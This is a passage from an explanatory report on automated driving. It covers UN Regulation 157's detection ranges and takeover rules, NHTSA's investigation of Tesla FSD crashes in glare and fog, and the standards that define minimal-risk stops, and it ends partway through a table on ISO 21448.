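The regulation limits a car's top speed according to its detection range, the distance at which its sensors can reliably recognize a target. The minimum range is 46 metres for 60 km/h, 75 metres for 90 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. The next table compares those distances with the ten-second wait.

| | 60 km/h | 90 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
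| Distance covered in 10 seconds | 167 m | 250 m | 361 m |
| Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 78 m | 163 m |
| Total | 201 m | 328 m | 524 m |
| Minimum detection range | 46 m | 75 m | 150 m |
| Time to cover the detection range | 2.8 s | 3.0 s | 4.2 s |

Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects something 100 metres ahead that may be a shadow or a lost tyre. It will get there in 2.8 seconds, before the transition demand has to escalate. At 60 km/h it has six seconds, still less than the ten allowed for the driver to respond. A carmaker could fit sensors with a much longer range than the minimum, but to leave room for the full sequence at 130 km/h, they would need to resolve a small object more than 500 metres away. The car may well ask the driver to take over, and the regulation lists a fallen load as a reason to do so, but it has to deal with the object itself in the meantime.

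The minimum detection ranges determine how long the car can remain unsure about what is ahead before it must brake. The regulation bases them on braking at 5 metres per second squared, and a car at 130 km/h needs 130 metres to stop at that rate. The minimum range at that speed is 150 metres, which leaves 20 metres, or about half a second of travel. This time is also about half a second at most other speeds from 70 km/h upwards, and about one second at 60 km/h.

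Slowing down while the car takes a second look at an object helps, as it did in the earlier example with the dark patch. If a car travelling at 130 km/h first detects an object 150 metres away and holds its speed for 1.5 seconds, it then has to brake at 6.8 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared during those 1.5 seconds, it then has to brake at 5.6. If it first detects the object at 200 metres, the two figures are 4.5 and 3.7, both within ordinary braking.

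The regulation distinguishes the top speed a carmaker declares from the speed the system may choose at a given moment, because poor conditions can shorten the detection range or lengthen the braking distance. The system must continuously check its detection range and adjust its speed. If fog cuts the range from 150 metres to 75, the table of minimum ranges implies a limit of 90 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, a range of 150 metres supports about 103 km/h if the system keeps its half-second allowance. The carmaker has to describe how the system does this and convince the authority's testers that it works.

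### What the car has to do by itself

Under the regulation, a collision risk is imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot prevent the crash. The system must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, which is separate from the minimal risk manoeuvre and needs no warning period. It may brake as hard as the car can and, if it has enough information about its surroundings, steer across a lane marking. It may swerve only if that is at least as safe as braking and does not force another driver to brake harder than they can manage. At 130 km/h, the risk from a stationary object becomes imminent at 130 metres, so the object 100 metres ahead, if it is real, already requires an emergency manoeuvre.

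An emergency manoeuvre may end only when the risk disappears or the driver switches the system off. If the risk disappears, the system carries on driving. The car can therefore release the brakes if a closer view shows that what looked like a tyre was a shadow, although the traffic behind may already have had to brake.

Some duties come with figures. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. It must also avoid a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane, provided that the time to collision at that moment is longer than

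v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at the last point where braking at 6 metres per second squared would still match the other vehicle's speed, and the 0.35 seconds allow for the system's delay. If the car is doing 100 km/h and the other vehicle 60, v is 11.1 and the limit is 1.28 seconds, or a gap of about 14 metres. The duty applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. In effect, the regulation fixes how quickly perception has to settle on the reading "this vehicle is moving into my lane".

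Up to 60 km/h, the car must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. Above 60 km/h, it only needs to have strategies that reduce the potential for a collision. Uber's car in Tempe was travelling at 72 km/h, so the weaker rule would have applied if the regulation had covered that kind of road. The regulation also forbids the system from causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. In situations where the regulation sets no specific figure, the system is expected to do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

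The regulation has one short clause on perception errors that occur without any broken part. A single such error "should not induce" a hazardous event, whereas nearly every other duty uses "shall". The carmaker must explain the design that prevents such an event, but the choice of method is left entirely to the carmaker. The clause covers the situation in which most doubts about shadows arise. A planner that widens its margins for uncertain labels, as Peng and colleagues' does, would be one way to satisfy it.

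### How well people take over

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what the driver has to do in that time. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested 32 people in a driving simulator. The automated car alerted them to take over either five or seven seconds before it reached an obstacle. With five seconds, people decided faster but generally drove worse.

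People take longer to resume control when no obstacle is approaching. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 mph (113 km/h) and asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest person took nearly 26 seconds. Under Regulation 157, the car would already be stopping by the time someone that slow took over, though the vibration at four seconds, which the experiment did not include, would probably have hurried them.

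Drivers also need time to steer well after they take the wheel. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) measured steering after the automation switched off and found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their position in the lane. They did better when the handover came at regular intervals than when it came because they had looked away. A car at 130 km/h travels more than 1.2 kilometres in 35 seconds. The regulation checks where the driver is looking at the moment of takeover, which cannot detect poor steering half a minute later.

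All three experiments used simulators, where a crash has no consequences, so people may react differently in a real car. But the results agree that people can usually take the wheel within ten seconds if the road ahead is clear, and that they handle a hazard badly if they face one as they take over. A transition demand therefore suits cases where the car becomes unsure gradually, such as when fog thickens or lane lines fade.

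### Level 3 cars

Few carmakers have sold a Level 3 system, and the early systems all worked only in slow traffic. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for the S-Class and the electric EQS, at up to 60 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with a system for the 7 Series, also limited to 60 km/h. Mercedes raised its limit to 95 km/h in 2025, but only for a car in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front makes perception easier, because its driver will usually react first to an obstacle such as a lost tyre.

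None of these systems came near the permitted 130 km/h, and by January 2026 buyers still could not get a car that let its driver read at that speed. That month, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class.

China, by contrast, began by approving individual models. In December 2025 its industry ministry cleared Level 3 cars from Changan and Arcfox for certain roads in Chongqing and Beijing. It has since published a mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the standard, a Level 3 car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over.

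### The general regulation on automated driving

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. In June 2026 the UN body that writes vehicle rules adopted a broader framework for automated driving systems, including those with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first set of global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the adoption to 24 June.

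The framework consists of two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. One is a global technical regulation, which has no force in a country until that country brings it into its own law. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft to help it settle the US position. The other is Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and accept one another's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object, so the earliest it can be adopted is the end of January 2027.

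The two draft texts approach safety differently from Regulation 157. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, describes a "safety assurance" approach that, unlike Regulation 157, sets no numerical performance requirements. The carmaker must show that it manages safety properly, argue with evidence that the system is safe enough, and report problems once the cars are on the road. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN body that the drafts rely more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests.

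This approach suits systems that have to work on city streets, where nobody could write a formula for every situation as the regulation does for vehicles that cut in. It also makes the result harder to check from outside, because anyone can time whether a car waits ten seconds, but outsiders have to rely on the authority's judgment of a safety argument.

For fallback, the new texts distinguish between features that need a person to take over and those that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by a vehicle security software company, explains that a feature that needs a person must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". This term is slightly weaker than "minimal risk condition", since risk can be mitigated without being as low as possible.

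The requirements specify when the car must reach this condition, but not how it must do so or what the end state must be. Under a draft of the accompanying guidance, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the car is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The draft's examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. A May 2026 proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) sets a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in an annex table.

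Regulation 157 will continue alongside the new general regulation for now. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the general regulation, which would let carmakers choose between the two. It also lists another supplement to Regulation 157, due for a vote in March 2027.

In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, proposed a series of changes to strengthen the new rules on handover, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Several would add requirements that Regulation 157 already contains. Warnings would have to escalate if the person was slow to respond, and films and games on the car's screens would have to stop when the handover began. If the person was not properly engaged when the available time ran out, the car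 would have to cancel the handover and stop.

Two of the proposals go further than Regulation 157. In the first, the system would reduce its control gradually as the person took over, and could take it back if the person was not controlling the car safely. This addresses the unsteady steering that Merat and colleagues measured. In the second, the person would have to show an appropriate response to the transition as well as look in the right direction. Another change would require the car to fall back to a mitigated risk condition without starting a handover when there was too little time for one.

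## When the system does not know it cannot see: Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare and fog

Under Regulation 157, a Level 3 system must continuously check its detection range, and it can issue a transition demand because of fog only after it has detected the fog. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system and has no transition demand. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust impaired the cameras while FSD was engaged. The agency suspects that the cars warned their drivers too late or not at all.

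### From four crashes to 3.2 million cars

NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The agency had four crash reports of the kind US carmakers must file when a driving automation system was in use. In one crash, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. The case covered an estimated 2,410,002 cars.

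NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and lists nine crashes, seven from crash reports and two from Tesla. The Arizona crash is still the only fatal one. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall, and usually takes up to 18 months, which would be September 2027 here.

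NHTSA's description of the suspected defect changed between the two stages. In 2024 it was a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which concerns how the car drives in fog. In 2026 it was a failure of the degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. The 2026 description suits a Level 2 system better, because a car that drives badly in fog can still be reasonably safe if its driver learns of the problem in time.

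### What degradation detection has to notice

An object detector gives confidence scores only to the objects it detects. If glare hides a lorry from it, the planner receives the same list of objects as it would for an empty road, so a separate program has to judge the quality of the camera image. Tesla developed one in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and sent it to existing and new cars as a software update.

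NHTSA limits the case to conditions that a car cannot clear for itself. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and an exposure adjustment with some bright light. Fog and dust stay in front of the lens, and they have no obvious starting point. In fog, the contrast between an object and its background shrinks with distance d roughly as

C = C₀ × 0.05^(d/V)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and V is the visibility, the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, a dark car keeps 47 per cent of its contrast at 25 metres and 22 per cent at 50. A degradation detector has to decide when the distance at which the cameras still work has become too short for the car's speed. Glare can arrive within a few frames, as a car comes out of a tunnel or rounds a bend.

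In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses. In each of them, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

The remedy depends on whether the system lost track of a vehicle or never detected it. If a vehicle 40 metres ahead vanishes from the tracker without turning off or changing lanes, that suggests something is wrong with the camera's view, and software could respond by slowing the car. If the detector never registered the vehicle, only a check of the image or another sensor could reveal the problem. NHTSA does not say how many crashes were of each type.

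Tesla began work on an update to the function on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on the Arizona crash and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was also concerned about the updated version.

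The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has also examined more reports than it has counted. It requested data on 22 reported crashes in December 2025 (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025)) and on eight in March 2026 (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026)).

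Even a complete count of crashes would not show whether FSD is worse than a human driver in glare, because people crash in glare too and nobody has published how far FSD has driven in those conditions. The crashes are better evidence of whether the warning works.

Drivers' complaints are little help here. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none for this case, whereas the agency counted 25,900 incident reports about Teslas that braked for no reason. Drivers notice a needless stop, but they don't notice when glare dazzles a camera for ten seconds on an empty road, so they have nothing to report.

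### The seconds between glare and an alert

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation if it does not answer fully, according to the letter. The agency announced the end of its investigation into unneeded braking by Tesla vehicles the same day, Reuters reported in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

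In one request about poor visibility, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise a problem after an obstruction comes into view, to decide after that recognition whether to stay engaged or disengage, to alert the driver after first detection, and to disengage after the alert. The agency also asks what the car does with its brakes and steering in the meantime, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

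A hypothetical example shows why these intervals matter. A car is travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres a second) when glare hides a stationary vehicle 120 metres ahead. The driver relies on the alert, takes 1.5 seconds to respond to it, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

| | Late recognition | Early recognition | Late recognition, but the car starts slowing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare to recognition | 2.0 s | 0.5 s | 2.0 s |
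| Recognition to alert | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Alert to driver's braking | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Distance left when the driver brakes | 20 m | 57 m | 26 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 45 m | 45 m | 26 m |
| Result | Hits the vehicle at about 67 km/h | Stops 13 m short | Stops just short |

In the third column the car slows at 3 metres per second squared from the moment it recognises the problem, without waiting for the driver. This gentle braking compensates for a recognition delay that would otherwise lead to a severe crash. Like slowing for the doubtful dark patch, it depends on the software detecting that its perception is uncertain. If recognition took four seconds, no later step could help much, because the car would already be 20 metres from the obstacle.

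The driver's 1.5 seconds is optimistic compared with the takeover times that researchers have measured in simulators, although the drivers in those studies were not facing an emergency.

### The threshold for a warning

Degradation detection has the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms as object detection. NHTSA's letter covers two versions of Tesla's degradation detection, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For both, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training data contained, where Tesla set the threshold, and how often the function was right and wrong, both when it reported degradation and when it did not. NHTSA also asks about changes since April 2023 that reduced false alarms and needless slowing in poor visibility, and whether Tesla saw more missed detections as a result.

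Impaired views are rare, which makes the alert threshold hard to set. If 50 out of 10,000 minutes of driving involved a seriously impaired view, a function that caught 90 per cent of those minutes and raised a false alert in 2 per cent of the others would give correct alerts for 45 minutes and false alerts for 199. More than four in five of its alerts would be false, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them.

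A company can respond by improving the function, raising the threshold or making the alert less annoying. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. Tesla may have a good reason, for example if the red alert was usually false. But a silent message reaches only drivers who look at the screen, and in these crashes the drivers who most needed a warning were those who did not know there was a problem.

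Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those on alerts, false alarms and the individual crashes, but not for the request about time intervals. By early December NHTSA had announced neither a finding nor a recall, and a 5 December article by the Chinese motoring account 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, still described the investigation as open.

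### Cameras alone

Tesla's older cars combined cameras with a forward radar, which works in fog and glare. In its letter, NHTSA asks what each sensor has contributed to FSD since 2020, and how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had already given NHTSA the document, which the agency considers particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, and little can be concluded from the title alone.

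Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar lowered the system's signal-to-noise ratio and that people drive with their eyes. According to 试驾备忘录, he has also said that conflicting data from several sensors confuse the system, and that this ambiguity is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor.

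When the camera reports a clear road and the radar reports an object ahead, the planner needs a rule for choosing between them, and a bad rule causes needless braking. Radar would not have settled every case, because conventional car radar has trouble telling a stopped vehicle from a bridge or a road sign. But removing radar leaves the camera's error in place and takes away the disagreement that could have exposed it. The planner could have slowed down in response to that disagreement without determining which sensor was right.

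The comparison with human eyes also leaves out what NHTSA is investigating, which is whether the system detects when its cameras can't see well. People see badly in glare, but they know it and can squint, pull down the visor or ease off the accelerator. A camera-only car would need to detect its own impairment just as reliably.

Electrek reports that Tesla removed the radar against the advice of engineers who warned that the environment could interfere with cameras. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which summarises a later Electrek report, adds that Musk accepted in private messages that high-resolution radar plus cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. This objection differs from the one about confusion, and better radar would resolve it. Electrek, a persistent critic of Tesla's approach, also points to condensation between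 a camera's lens and its outer cover, which no software update can fully fix.

Tesla's technical answer to glare is what it calls direct photon counting. In the closing summary of its first stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA notes that Tesla presented this in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The name suggests that the neural network receives the sensor's raw light readings instead of a finished picture, which could help because raw readings can preserve smaller differences in brightness. A sensor might record brightness on a scale from 0 to 4,095, while an ordinary picture has only 256 steps. If a white van read 3,905 and the bright sky behind it read 3,915, a simple conversion would put both in the same step, and the van would disappear.

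The method fails when direct sunlight pushes both readings to the maximum of 4,095, because the raw data then contain no van either. Raw readings also would not undo the effects of fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of photon counting, the test results in reduced visibility, and a list of the hardware and software versions that have the feature. For each crash, it wants Tesla's assessment of whether photon counting would have improved the outcome. It also asks whether Tesla adjusted its warning thresholds because of the feature. A car that handles glare better could reasonably warn less often, but if Tesla adjusted the thresholds after overestimating the improvement, its cars could now fail to give warnings that they used to give.

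### A driver who may not know

Tesla says the driver remains responsible at all times. According to CJME, a Canadian news outlet, the company has told regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and they must be ready to intervene at any time. That description matches SAE International's definition of Level 2. NHTSA can still find a defect, because the test under US law is whether a product creates an unreasonable risk to safety, whatever its automation level.

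Tesla's detailed defence is secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to permanently withhold the company's answers on reduced visibility, arguing that competitors could use them and that ill-intentioned people could use them to damage the brand. In April 2026, in a separate case brought by the Washington Post, a federal judge accepted that Tesla's crash narratives and software versions can stay confidential (Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026)). The public account of the nine crashes therefore comes almost entirely from NHTSA's short summaries.

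The argument that the driver is responsible is strongest in thick fog, which she can see and should recognize as unsuitable for FSD. Even so, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) notes that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that choosing suitable conditions was their job. The argument is weaker for glare, because a driver with the visor down may see the vehicle ahead clearly and have no reason to think that the cameras do not.

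The driver would then find out only when the car failed to slow. At 90 km/h, a car that brakes comfortably at 3 metres per second squared has to start about 104 metres from a stationary vehicle. Hard braking still works until about 45 metres away. The car covers the distance between those two points in 2.4 seconds, so a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has 0.9 seconds to conclude that the car is not going to brake. The owner of the Tesla in Toney at least felt the wheel turn. Here, the driver has to notice that the car is not braking, or take her eyes off the road to see that the vehicle has vanished from the car's display.

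NHTSA is also concerned about what Tesla has told drivers. In May 2024 an official emailed the company a list of posts on its X account that he thought could lead people to see FSD as a chauffeur or a robotaxi. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. Several concern visibility. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk, replying to a post saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe these claims have little reason to take over when the sun is low.

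Tesla's robotaxis use software developed from FSD. NHTSA asked in its *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) how these cars would stay safe in glare, fog, dust, rain and snow, including when the conditions appear mid-ride, and how they would reach a minimal risk condition. Tesla's reply to a follow-up question is confidential in full, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). If the software registers no problem, a Level 2 driver may still see the vehicle ahead and brake, but a robotaxi never begins its minimal risk manoeuvre.

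## What the standards require of a minimal-risk stop

A car that detects a problem with its cameras still has to end the trip, and its last resort is to stop. Other drivers can hit a stopped car, so stopping in a live motorway lane may be more dangerous than continuing to move. Engineers, lawyers and standards bodies disagree about whether stopping in the lane is good enough, and about who may start the car again.

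### A definition that changed in 2021

The best-known definition of a minimal risk condition is in J3016, the SAE International taxonomy that also defines the automation levels. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper by the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, quotes an earlier version, which covered any condition that a user or an automated driving system might bring about, as part of the fallback, to lower the risk of a crash when the trip had to end early. In 2021 SAE International changed this to "a stable, stopped condition". A car driving to its depot at 20 km/h might have met the earlier definition, but it would not meet the 2021 one until it stopped.

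Neither version of J3016 specifies where the car should stop. A note in the 2021 version allows it to stop in its path, leave the traffic lanes or drive back to a depot, depending on the failure, the operational design domain (ODD) and the conditions at the time. J3016 defines terms and imposes no requirements, and SAE International warns against using it to call a feature unsafe or non-compliant.

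*Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, keeps the words "stable, stopped" and covers the risk of other losses as well as collisions. German law is stricter about where the car stops. According to *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, the car must stop in the safest possible place and turn on its hazard lights, with due regard to the traffic around it. The word "possible" leaves open whether a car with poor sensors may stop somewhere less safe than a car with good ones.

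J3016 also distinguishes a minimal risk condition from the result of a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the vehicle brings itself to a controlled stop because the automated driving system no longer works or a Level 3 user has not responded. Regulation 157 uses the term minimal risk manoeuvre for the stop that follows an unanswered transition demand. So a car stopped in its lane can be in a minimal risk condition under one text but not under another.

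### Parking, or stopping in the lane

The consortium's paper divides the outcomes into "park vehicle", in which the car leaves the traffic lanes, and "stop-in-path", in which it makes a controlled stop where it is. Under the paper, parking is preferable, but the car may stop in its path if heavy traffic blocks the way to the roadside, an axle breaks, snow causes a whiteout or a flood closes the road.

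Two of its examples concern perception. If several redundant sensors give conflicting information on a large scale, the car should stop in its path, and the consortium counts this as a minimal risk condition. If an insect swarm disables several sensors at once, the car should also stop in its path, but the consortium classes this as failure mitigation because the system can no longer drive.

The consortium also wanted every car to remain able to make a controlled stop throughout a trip. At 120 km/h, braking at 4 metres per second squared takes about eight seconds and 139 metres, so backup power has to run the brakes and steering for at least that long. Once stopped, the car should stay in place without power, which matters on a hill.

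The paper did not settle how long a car should try to reach the roadside before stopping in the lane. It asked standards bodies to write acceptance criteria for that decision and noted that J3016 had none for any minimal risk condition.

### The best stop this car can make

In an essay on Stanford's cyberlaw site, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that J3016 uses "minimal risk condition" for two ideas. He proposes an "attainable" minimal risk condition, the best state the car can reach given all its limits, and an "expected" one, the state it should reach if the automated driving system imposed no limits of its own.

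If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car cannot reach the shoulder even with better software, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same applies when a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. But if a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the car may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. A stop in the lane may then be the best it can do, but a stop on the shoulder is still expected because the vehicle can move and the road is open. Smith counts this as a failure of the automated driving system, though not necessarily a blameworthy one.

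The distinction matters most for perception problems. If low sun blinds a car's cameras while everyone else drives on, stopping in the lane is a failure under Smith's proposal, but J3016 may count it as a minimal risk condition.

Smith also argues that without such a floor the definition of Level 4 becomes circular. Engineers have long treated a traffic-jam system that always stops in its lane when the user does not respond as the standard example of Level 3. But if the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can achieve, this system always achieves it, which is the test for Level 4. A company could in effect reach Level 4 by limiting what its car can do.

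Smith concedes that his proposal requires separating the automated driving system from the rest of the vehicle, which is hard to do for a part such as a brake actuator. The expected condition also depends on how good the automated driving system is assumed to be. In dense fog, a car with lidar and an accurate map might creep to the shoulder where a camera-only car could not. He answers that a poor design does not lower the expectation, which means the expectation rises as the best designs improve.

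### Ranking the places to stop

Smith had earlier proposed a hierarchy of stopping places, from an active lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park or the front of a hospital's emergency department. *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) also calls for hierarchies, because cars can lose abilities in many ways, and no single stopping procedure suits them all. A car that has lost one camera may still reach a car park, for example, but one that has lost its steering cannot.

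Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, summarise how Gyllenhammar and colleagues would judge whether a stop is acceptable. The answer depends on how often the car makes such stops, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. Multiplying the three gives a rough measure of risk, as these invented figures show:

| Stop | Stops per million km | Chance of being hit, per hour | Time until someone clears it | Collisions per billion km |
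|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway shoulder | 10 | 0.02% | 2 hours | 4 |
| Motorway lane | 1 | 2% | 15 minutes | 5 |
| Motorway lane | 1 | 2% | 1 hour | 20 |

Stopping in the lane is a hundred times as dangerous per hour as stopping on the shoulder, but if rescue is quick and lane stops are few, they add little more risk in total than shoulder stops. If the rescue takes an hour, the risk quadruples. Rescue time depends on recovery crews and remote staff, so a rule about the car alone cannot control it.

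Regulators would need records of bad stops to estimate any of these figures. In April 2026 SAE commented on the draft UN rules for automated driving systems, in a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. SAE pointed out that companies would have to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a completed stop in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place.

### Three kinds of manoeuvre

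The International Organization for Standardization, known as ISO, published a standard for the manoeuvre itself in July 2024. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), numbered ISO 23793-1, applies to light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 and defines three types:

| Type | What the car does | What it must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Brakes without steering along the lane | Brake and stay stable |
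| 2. In-lane stop | Brakes while keeping to its lane | Brake, steer and locate the lane |
| 3. Road shoulder stop | Leaves the traffic lanes and stops on the shoulder | All of this, and find a clear path to the shoulder |

How much the first two types differ depends on speed and the road. A car that brakes in a straight line on a bend with a radius of one kilometre drifts sideways by about s²/(2 × 1,000) metres over a stopping distance of s metres. From 60 km/h, braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 35 metres to stop and drifts 0.6 metres, which would probably keep it in its lane. From 100 km/h, it needs 96 metres and drifts 4.6 metres, which would put it in the next lane or off the road.

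ISO allows a car to steer along its lane using a boundary located from crash barriers, magnetic markers or its position on a digital map, as well as from painted lines. A car that loses sight of the lines in fog may therefore still be able to make an in-lane stop.

The standard contains test procedures for the first two types. A second part deals with the shoulder stop, the manoeuvre most people would want from the car. ISO registered that part as a new project in August 2024, and Kröger and Brettin still cited it as a draft in 2026.

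The car must consider its own condition and the traffic when choosing a type of stop. It should stop in the safest way it can, which may not be the quickest, and keep looking for ways to reduce risk as it slows. It may change to another type on the way. For example, if it heads for the shoulder and finds a broken-down lorry there, it can stop in its lane instead. It may also break a traffic rule, such as a ban on stopping, if that minimises the risk. ISO gives principles for these choices and leaves the company to set the thresholds.

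Coming to rest is not enough for a stop to qualify as a minimal-risk stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without any analysis of the surroundings is not a minimal risk manoeuvre, since any manoeuvre can happen to end in a minimal risk condition. ISO's approach is consistent with this, because it sets detection requirements even for the straight stop. Collision avoidance also keeps running separately throughout, so a car already slowing for the shoulder must still brake harder for a pedestrian.

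### When a pause becomes a minimal-risk stop

ISO gives an example state diagram, which companies may adapt. In it, the automated driving system is active in two modes, normal operation and the minimal risk manoeuvre. The manoeuvre leads to the minimal risk condition, after which the car enters "sustained standstill management", which holds it in place, or a person drives it. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system may not return to normal operation by itself. According to Kröger and Brettin, resuming after the stop always requires human interaction.

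ISO does not count temporary stops inside the operational design domain, during which the system can still drive, as minimal-risk stops. If a robotaxi stops short of a dark patch and a better lidar view shows that it is a shadow, the robotaxi may drive on without asking anyone. If it makes the same stop because low sun has left its sensors too impaired for driving, it has made a minimal risk manoeuvre and needs a person before it can resume.

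A company therefore has a practical reason to class as many stops as possible as temporary, especially if it has a large fleet and a small remote staff. ISO 23793-1 does not prevent this. It does not specify how a system should detect a failure or when it should start the manoeuvre, which are the harder parts of the problem for a car that is unsure what it sees. The standard omits them because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the cases.

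### Taking a shadow through ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the decisions that ISO 23793-1 leaves open but gives no threshold for them. It deals with safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means avoiding risks that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug.

ISO 21448 distinguishes functional insufficiencies from triggering conditions. A functional insufficiency is a permanent weakness, either a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns that weakness into dangerous behaviour. For example, a detector that sometimes mistakes hard-edged shadows for obstacles has an insufficiency all year, but it has no effect until low sun casts such shadows from a row of trees.

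In outline, a company would take the shadow through these steps:

| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
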